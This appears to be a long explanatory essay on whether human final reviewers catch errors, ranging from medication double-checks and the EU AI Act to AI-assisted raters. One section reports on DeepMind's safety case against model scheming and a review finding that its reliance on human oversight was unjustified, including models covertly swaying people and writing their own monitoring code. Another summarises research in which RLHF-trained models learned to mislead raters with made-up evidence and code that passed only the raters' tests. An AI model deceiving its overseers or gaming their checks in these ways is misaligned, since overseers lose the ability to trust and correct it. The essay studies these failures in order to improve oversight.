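Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses.

| What happened when the rules required a double check | Doses | Share |
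|---|---|---|
| The second nurse checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| The first nurse shared information that could sway the second | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses nearly always double-checked, but hardly ever independently. For example, a nurse who says "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" has given her colleague the answer. The researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors for these doses. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

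The study does not show that double-checking is useless, because its result was compatible with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. It included only 36 independent checks, which is too few to judge that method. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked without being required to. This may mean that people check better when they have a reason to, or that careful nurses ask for more checks.

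A small randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues in 2018 had a more hopeful result. It used a simulation to test whether nurses would notice a vial containing the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Single nurses caught the wrong vial 54% of the time, while pairs always caught it. The wrong dose was caught by 9% of single nurses and 33% of pairs. Two nurses working separately at the single-nurse rates would have caught about 79% of the wrong vials and 17% of the wrong doses, so the pairs showed no sign of shirking. But two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose, the kind of error that a final reviewer most needs to catch. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of double-checking in 2020 and found insufficient evidence that it reduces errors.

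Breast screening offers a better test of independence, because many programmes have two specialists read every mammogram and some hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed records of about 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. Second readers were more likely to agree with a decision to recall a woman for tests when they could see it. Disagreement would have sent the case to arbitration, where other readers might have decided that she did not need the tests.

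Centres that hid the first reader's verdict from the second recalled slightly fewer women, with no clear difference in how many cancers they found. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer where the second reader was blinded, compared with 20.6% elsewhere. The two groups of centres may have differed in other ways. A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) dealt with this problem by alternating monthly between blinded and unblinded reading in the same programme. Blinded reading found a larger share of the cancers but also led to more recalls.

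Seeing a colleague's verdict mattered in all the studies, but their findings differ on whether hiding it mainly prevents false alarms or misses. The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers probably explains some of this variation. Suppose two independent reviewers each miss 20% of errors. Together they miss 4% if either can stop an item, but 36% if both must object, which is more than one reviewer would miss alone.

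The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, describes two ways to use a second reviewer in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a sequential check, one person reviews another's decision, which leaves time for reflection and makes it clear who decided what. In a parallel check, two people judge at the same time without knowing each other's answer. The EDPS expects parallel checks to reduce bias from the first judgement, but if both reviewers can see the same software recommendation, it can still mislead them both.

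### The argument for human sign-off

Organisations often defend an automated system by pointing out that a person approves its results. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer can detect the system's errors.
2. The reviewer has the time and information to do so.
3. The reviewer has the authority to refuse.
4. The reviewer judges independently of the system.

Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that human approval makes the system safe, because a reviewer who can detect errors will still miss some.

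The premise about detection is weakest for errors that do not show up in a single case. If a bank's software rejects slightly more women than equally creditworthy men, a loan officer who reads one rejected application may find nothing wrong, because the error is visible only across thousands of decisions. Errors in unusual cases can also be hard to catch. The EDPS describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, particularly for rare cancers on which its developers had not trained it well. The developers had expected oncologists to catch such mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the software.

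Time is easier to measure. In an earlier example, a pharmacist should have spent about 9 minutes on each prescription that passed a software check. If she has 200 to approve in a day, she needs about 30 hours. An eight-hour shift without breaks gives her 2.4 minutes for each. Her hospital could truthfully say that a professional reviews every prescription, even though she has only about a quarter of the time she needs.

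From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The way the software presented its results also made them hard to judge. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were responsible for checking the notices. Many approved them without proper review because managers had set volume targets.

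The Polish case also casts doubt on the premise about authority, since some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Britain, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Even reviewers with formal authority may be afraid to use it. A caseworker who follows the software and is wrong can blame the software, but if she overrides it and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone. The EDPS notes that this fear can stop people from overriding a recommendation, so an employer who wants reviewers to use their authority has to protect those whose reasonable overrides turn out to be mistaken.

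Experiments on automation bias have shown that a machine's advice can change professional judgement, which undermines the premise about independence. The EDPS cites field evidence from an audit of VioGén, software that Spanish police use to estimate the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the approval rates for coding agents, this figure does not by itself prove poor review. But if the software were wrong in 10% of cases, officers would have followed at least half of its mistakes.

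Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Automation* that medical oversight requires competence and independent judgement, not just a person's presence. Their paper is conceptual and offers no new data, but they call for research on how far human and AI errors coincide, which would test this premise directly.

A reviewer may also be independent of the software but not of the employer. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received AI recommendations. The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair system than an unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. The EDPS therefore adopts a condition that the four premises leave out, that the reviewer must want to prevent the harm. Robodebt staff had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices,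 but their managers rewarded them for sending them.

All four of these conditions have to hold in the same case. If each holds 90% of the time, all four hold in 60–90% of cases, depending on how often they fail together. They probably often fail together, because an understaffed office tends to have hurried reviewers, poor training and managers who dislike delays.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act turns parts of this argument into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. *Article 14*, as amended, mainly concerns *providers*, the companies that develop these systems, and requires them to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Article 26* requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, to choose suitable people to oversee them.

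| Premise | What the two articles require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can detect errors | The reviewer can understand the system's limits and interpret its output, and has the necessary competence and training | What share of errors the reviewer should catch |
| The reviewer has time and information | The reviewer can monitor the system and has the "necessary support" | How long a review should take |
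| The reviewer can refuse | The reviewer has the authority and the means to override the output or stop the system | How to protect a reviewer who refuses |
| The reviewer judges independently | The reviewer can stay aware of automation bias | Whether the reviewer should judge before seeing the output |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias. Providers must enable reviewers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other, and they found nothing in the legislative history to explain why it includes only this one.

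They also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the bias appears in the deployer's workplace, where workload and targets influence how people check. A software company could include a good warning about automation bias but have no control over a hospital that gives its pharmacist 2.4 minutes per prescription. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring support and training, although it does not mention the bias.

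Awareness may also achieve little. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, explaining automation errors to students did not reduce their omission errors. A provider could therefore comply with this duty without making reviewers better at noticing what the system has missed.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people from a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Either person can therefore stop a wrong match, which is safer than acting on one person's approval. The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article does not require deployers to hide one person's verdict from the other, and both people know that the software has found a match.

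The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates that law to 27 July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

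One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards to show companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Many users were not ready either. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared for their obligations.

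Dennstädt and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. But a regulator would first have to show that oversight was inadequate, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when a reviewer understands a system well enough. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove because many decisions have no agreed correct answer to compare with the reviewer's. They want standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. A standard could also require deployers to measure how many planted errors their reviewers miss, which would be much easier to inspect than the reviewers' awareness.

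### Who benefits from a signature

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer its critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, which gives the public false assurance, and both the agency and the software company can avoid responsibility for the results.

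Whether Green is right about a particular system depends on what the agency would have done without a reviewer. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases, officials working alone make 50 wrong decisions, while an algorithm makes 100, of which a reviewer corrects 40, leaving 60. If the agency would have adopted the algorithm anyway, the reviewer prevents 40 wrong decisions. If it adopted the algorithm only because a reviewer made it acceptable, there are 10 more wrong decisions than when officials worked alone.

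To prove his point about legitimacy, Green would therefore have to show both that review is poor and that the promise of review persuaded agencies to use systems they would otherwise have rejected. Watson for Oncology is some support for the second claim, since its developers counted on doctors to correct its mistakes.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before they start. The EDPS discusses a similar proposal that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Either approach would have exposed the Polish job centres' problem earlier than a rule that only gave advisers an override button.

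The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who works with a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and the company behind it.

An accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows both the strength and the limits of her idea. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They brought no criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators found that the company had done too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. The driver had some control, since she could have watched the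 road, but Uber had given her a long, monotonous monitoring task of a kind that people are known to do badly.

Making a named person responsible can also help that person to refuse. A pharmacist who must answer for every prescription she signs can tell her manager that she will not approve 200 a day. EU medicines law applies this principle to drug manufacturing, where a company may not sell a batch until a "qualified person" has certified it. A manager who wants to ship a doubtful batch needs that person's signature and cannot simply ignore an objection.

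This reply to Elish is convincing only if the reviewer can refuse without losing their job and has enough time to find a reason to refuse. Without those conditions, a named reviewer is just easier to blame. The experiments on accountability do not settle this, because they measured how carefully people checked a machine, not whether they stood up to an employer. Article 26 may help a little, since a reviewer under pressure could point out that the law requires the employer to give them authority and support.

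### An AI safety case that relied on oversight

AI developers also use the argument for human oversight to show that their models are safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerned *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

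One branch of DeepMind's safety case relied on a comparison with employees. DeepMind argued that people under a company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. A model under similar oversight would therefore have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not that stealthy.

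*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six reviewers examined this argument for about a day a week over three months and concluded that its reliance on human oversight was unjustified. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, who could refuse it, how quickly they could intervene or how they would shut the model down. It had labelled the evidence for the comparison with employees "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had worked in the past.

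They offered counterexamples from ordinary business. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the companies' normal controls let the changes through without anyone needing unusual stealth.

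The CrowdStrike case is the better of the two, because the reviewers defined severe harm as a loss of more than $1 billion or at least 100 deaths, and Knight Capital's loss was below that threshold. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as something that would significantly harm humanity, and even the CrowdStrike failure might not meet that definition. Both cases were accidents, so they show that a single bad change can get past human review and do great damage, but not how often a model trying to cause harm would succeed.

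The reviewers' other objections are stronger because they concern differences between employees and AI. A model can produce more work than people can read. Its copies share the same weaknesses, so one copy's mistake may appear in thousands of places at once. Companies also have a financial reason to relax oversight as they come to trust the model. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. A model may also help write the code that later checks its work, whereas a manager can usually assume that an employee did not write the software that monitors them.

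DeepMind had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses, and the reviewers praised it for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. They had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment. They claimed only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that the model would cause severe harm. They want developers to support claims about human oversight with evidence such as logs, near misses and proof that the controls were operating where the model was in use.

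## When AI help makes reviewers better or worse

AI developers depend on human review long before a model reaches users. People rate the model's answers during training, and developers use further ratings to decide whether a new version is better than the last. A rater who approves a wrong answer makes the same kind of mistake as a pharmacist who signs a wrong prescription. But the rater's mistake also affects later answers, because training makes the model more likely to produce whatever raters approve. Developers have therefore tried giving raters AI help, and their experiments provide some of the clearest evidence on when it improves a reviewer's judgement.

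### How a rater's mistakes become a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's ratings of a sample of a language model's answers to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate other answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. They use the reward model in place of people because people could never read every answer the language model produces during training.

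Random mistakes by raters do limited harm. Suppose raters misjudge 20% of answers, whatever the answer looks like. They approve 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so training still favours correct answers. Now suppose they approve 70% of wrong answers that contain an invented statistic, but only 60% of correct answers that admit some doubt. Training will then favour inventing statistics. Hiring more raters of the same kind would not help, because they would approve both kinds of answer at the same rates.

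In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers paid raters more for correct verdicts and gave them three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could also run. The table shows the raters' miss rate, which is how often they approved wrong answers.

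| Task and source of the reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the models had improved.

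The raters tried as hard as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But the errors had become harder to see. The trained model produced more convincing made-up evidence, more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more tangled programs. On one programming problem, its program passed every test that the raters wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

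The programming reward simulated human approval. Raters in a pilot had written about two simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that flaws in the ratings, rather than reward-based training in general, caused the problem. Both models were small even for 2024, and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experts working with current models.

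In the difficulty model of layered checks, some errors happen to be hard to catch. Here, training makes errors hard to catch because it removes the ones that raters notice and rewards the ones they overlook.

### Critics that look for bugs

One remedy is to give raters a second AI model that looks for mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained such a critic at OpenAI. To obtain known errors, they paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' experience in Python programming, then reviewed the programs. They spent about 50 minutes on each, but the critic caught substantially more of the hidden bugs.

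The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and made fewer false claims than the critic, but they caught only about as many bugs as the critic did alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out false alarms.

In a further test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its comments. In 24% of these cases, they found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without the critic, the rating fell that much only 6% of the time. The gap reflects both the critic's comments and its selection of which answers people reviewed again. The flagged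 answers included many errors that had already entered the training data as examples of good work.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved ratings, so they could not say whether doing so would have produced a better model. They also warned that critics might introduce new consistent biases. Contractors working alone will overlook somewhat different things, but if they all read the same critic's comments, they may all overlook what it missed. A critic could therefore reduce the total number of rating mistakes while making the remaining ones more systematic, and training amplifies systematic mistakes.

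### Sending uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind later asked which answers a person should judge and what help that person should see. They used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth.

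An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with that verdict on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time. Five or six people judged each sentence, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, although the paper's appendix gives 84.7%. On either figure, a company that had to choose between the AI and these raters would choose the AI.

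The researchers did better by dividing the sentences between them:

1. The AI checks the same sentence 50 times. Each time it splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict.
2. A program discards badly formatted attempts, which leaves about 33, and takes their majority verdict.
3. The share of attempts that agree with the majority becomes the AI's confidence. If 30 of 33 agree, its confidence is 91%.
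4. If confidence is above 62%, the AI's verdict stands and no person sees the sentence.
5. If confidence is 62% or lower, people judge the sentence and their majority verdict replaces the AI's.

This rule sent 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these and the people on 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. In general,

change in accuracy = share sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

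which here is 14.6% × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points.

The rule works only if the AI is less accurate when it is less confident. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the AI would have been right on about 87.7% of the sentences sent to people, and the people on 80.6%, so routing would have lowered overall accuracy to about 86.7%. Confidence need not be *calibrated*, but if it is, so that verdicts with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time, a company can set the threshold by comparing the AI's confidence with people's known accuracy.

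For routing to help, people and the AI must also make partly different errors. The AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on the 280 sentences than on the whole set, while people's accuracy was only 9 points lower. If people's accuracy had also been 27 points lower, they would have been right on about 53% of these sentences, and routing would again have reduced overall accuracy, to about 86.7%.

The 280 sentences contained nearly half of the AI's errors, about 111 of 236, so routing makes good use of limited human attention. But it gives no protection against the other 125 or so errors, because the AI was confident about those sentences and nobody reviews them under this rule. The reported gain may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

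### What the reviewer should see

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with these 280 sentences. This was a hard test because the AI was less accurate on the sentences than the people it was meant to help. Separate groups of about 70 people worked either unaided or with one of nine forms of help. All the aided groups read warnings that the AI could be misleading.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
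|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

The 45% figure follows from the other numbers in its row, and the researchers found the drop from 61.5% significant. Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly improved people's accuracy when the AI was right without significantly reducing it when the AI was wrong. The rise from 61.5% to 64.0% could easily have been due to chance.

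Evidence may help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right web page and misread it. People who see only the quotation can read it correctly, but if they also see a fluent explanation of why it supports the wrong verdict, they have to resist that explanation first. The version with two opposing arguments avoided this problem but gave people twice as much text as any other version, and they may have ignored the text. The AI also had no training in arguing both sides, so little can be inferred from the result about how well a better-designed debate could work.

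Whether help raises average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right in the cases people see:

change in accuracy = share AI right × gain when it is right − share AI wrong × loss when it is wrong

People shown reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points on the 60.5% of sentences where the AI was right and lost about 16 points on the rest. The net gain of about 2.5 points was not statistically significant. The next table assumes the two percentages in each row above stay the same as the AI becomes more reliable.

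| AI right on the cases people see | AI alone | People with evidence | People with evidence, reasoning and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 82% |

Reviewers do better with evidence alone than with the AI's verdict when the AI is unreliable. When it is reliable, the verdict helps them, but the AI does better still on its own. On these figures, showing the verdict is the best choice only when the AI's reliability is in a narrow range around 75%. The real rates would differ on easier sentences, but the table shows why one form of help can work well in a test on all cases but badly on the difficult ones that a routing rule sends to people.

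The researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, to test how much it could add to routing. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3% and reduced errors by more than a quarter compared with the AI alone.

### Practice changes the result

Some of that improvement may have come from practice. People from the earlier experiments could take part again, so many of the raters who saw the evidence had probably done the task before. The unaided raters whose votes produced the 89.3% were in the first experiment.

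A later wave drew on the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Working unaided, they judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the earlier unaided group. On the 280 difficult sentences, the figures were 74.1% and 67.3%. This improvement was about as large as the one the earlier raters had made with evidence.

Showing people evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including verdicts and the AI's confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy overall with unaided majority votes, 90.5% when people saw evidence, and 88.9% when they saw the full output.

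These figures make the 91.3% harder to interpret. It seems that routing helped reliably, while the benefit of evidence depended on who used it. Skilled raters have less to gain when the AI is right, because they would often have reached the same answer, and more to lose when it is wrong. Povyakalo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in breast screening, where the software's advice on difficult cancers hurt the best readers most.

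The problem also persisted in another test, where raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters were somewhat more accurate with the bonus (67.1%) than without it (61.4%). But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than those who worked unaided.

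### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Showing people a verdict worked better in a study of court papers. In the United States, a court can issue a *default judgment*, ordering someone to pay a debt without a trial, if that person never answers the lawsuit. Only 6% of people sued over debts in Los Angeles respond, so usually nobody points out defects in the claim, and court staff are the last defence. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages.

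In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely, 10% involved requests for too much money, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

They then built an assistant that finds the relevant pages and copies out passages that bear on each requirement. A program checks that each passage appears in the file and discards any that do not. A language model then writes a recommendation and a short explanation using only the remaining passages. The reviewer sees all of this, with links to the original pages.

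Sixty-six law students reviewed cases after 80 minutes of training, some with the AI assistant and some without. With it, accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher (a relative gain of 6.0%), and students worked 25.9% faster.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
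| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes followed wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. These losses were smaller than their gains from correct advice.

That balance alone does not show that they resisted bad advice. The assistant was right about 93% of the time, so losses on its mistakes had little effect on overall accuracy. Even the display that misled DeepMind's raters would have raised average accuracy with an assistant that was right that often, if its effects had been the same size. A better sign is that students with the assistant matched or slightly beat it on six of the seven requirements, which they could not have done by copying its answers. But they beat it by only about one point on average,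 and the researchers did not show that this difference was statistically significant.

The task also made wrong advice easier to catch. A student who read that the last payment was on 4 December could check the date on the linked page, which is much faster than searching the 55-page file for it. The largest time savings were on requirements of this kind. A fact-checker on the open web has no such file, and even a genuine quotation may come from an unreliable page. The study cannot show how much the quoted passages contributed, because no group of students saw recommendations without them.

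Average accuracy can also hide how many defects get through, which is the most important result for a final reviewer. Much of the improvement came from students raising fewer false objections. On requirements whose failure should block judgment, they accepted 91% of valid cases with the assistant, up from 82% without it. They also rejected 82% of invalid cases, up from 73%, but there were only 11 invalid cases, so the difference is a single case.

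Court staff might gain more from the assistant than the students, who had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist. The staff had less time and no standard checklist. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, six had defects that should have blocked judgment, but the court had rejected none on these requirements. However, staff also have months of experience, and DeepMind's later wave gives a reason to test whether help that is useful to beginners is useful to them. The researchers and the court are planning a year-long study.

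### The average across many experiments

Both studies compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Many experiments don't test the AI alone, which makes the AI's help look better than it is. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, the software 90%, and the two together 80%, the software has helped the doctor, but the hospital would have made fewer mistakes by using the software alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different measures, it expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reported an update limited to generative AI, such as language models.

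| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI help made people better on average, but the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. This looked like an improvement, but it does not continue in the newer studies.

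The update covers 420 papers and 1,955 results, but only 171 of them include the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. A second AI model rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors, though up to about one paper in ten could still have errors. The negative result shrank to −0.20 when the researchers removed unusual experiments.

An average also combines very different situations. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did better than either partner alone when the human was stronger (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the difference, as both had the same design and equally accurate AI.

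| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one of the two right, if their errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The last column shows what a person could achieve by always knowing whether to trust the AI or themselves. Both tasks offered plenty of room for improvement. People identifying birds came close to the limit, while people judging hotel reviews did worse than if they had accepted every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI.

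*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an exception in which the language model GPT-4o answered 71% of questions correctly, more than the average person, but people working with it did better still. People who are less accurate than the AI overall can therefore still add something, as long as they are right on enough of the cases it gets wrong.

### Telling good advice from bad

In the successful cases, the person or a rule could tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. People identifying birds could use their own knowledge, the law students could open the cited page, and DeepMind's routing rule used the AI's confidence. The raters who read fluent arguments for wrong answers had no quick way to tell them from arguments for right ones. Making the AI more accurate does not by itself solve this problem, because the remaining errors may be just as convincing.

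This also helps to explain why research on AI explanations has been disappointing. The 2024 analysis found that explanations did not significantly change the human–AI pair's performance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies to see whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people saw explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better partner alone (−0.31). When they saw both, the estimate was positive (+0.30) but too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

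A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations go with wrong answers. But none of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. The finding is also less encouraging for final reviewers than for laboratory participants, because reviewers seldom find out quickly whether an approval was correct.

Dividing the work is another way to avoid relying on people to judge the AI's advice. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this too was only a correlation. In DeepMind's most successful arrangement, the AI decided the cases on which it was confident. For the rest, it gathered evidence and people decided.

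The division of cases between the AI and people has to change as they improve. Judging by the overall results, practised raters' majority votes were right on about 78% of DeepMind's 280 difficult sentences. If a newer AI model did better on those sentences, sending them to the same raters would make the results worse. People might still be better on a smaller set of cases, but the company would have to run new tests to find out which.

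## Measuring and improving the final reviewer

To find out what its reviewers add, an organisation needs their conditional miss rate, which is the share of errors missed by earlier checks that the reviewers also miss. Approval rates, agreement with the software and scores on unaided tests are easier to collect, but they cannot replace this rate.

### Figures that look like a miss rate

Like an approval rate, an override rate does not show how well people review. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combined several kinds of data, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of these overrides (20.8% of all trials) replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

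Even the other 9.7 points are not enough to calculate a miss rate, because that also depends on how often the advice was wrong. People would have caught 65% of the mistakes if the advice was wrong in 15% of trials, but only 32% if it was wrong in 30%. Varying how much detail and explanation people saw changed how often they followed the AI, but the researchers detected no change in how well people told good advice from bad.

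Agreement with the machine also does not distinguish people who relied on it from people who would have reached the same answer anyway, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, therefore counts accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice as two kinds of mistake, which a single agreement rate mixes together.

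Unaided accuracy leaves out the effect of the earlier checks. The hospital pharmacist who missed 20% of errors when working alone missed up to 55% of those that got past the software. Her workload matters too. Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that researchers should judge reliance under realistic workload and error conditions. The hospital needs to know how well she catches errors at four in the afternoon with 60 prescriptions still to sign, which a test of 20 prescriptions in a quiet hour doesn't measure.

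### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a conditional miss rate is to plant known errors among the reviewer's ordinary work:

1. Collect real errors that got past the earlier checks in the past, or write new ones that resemble them.
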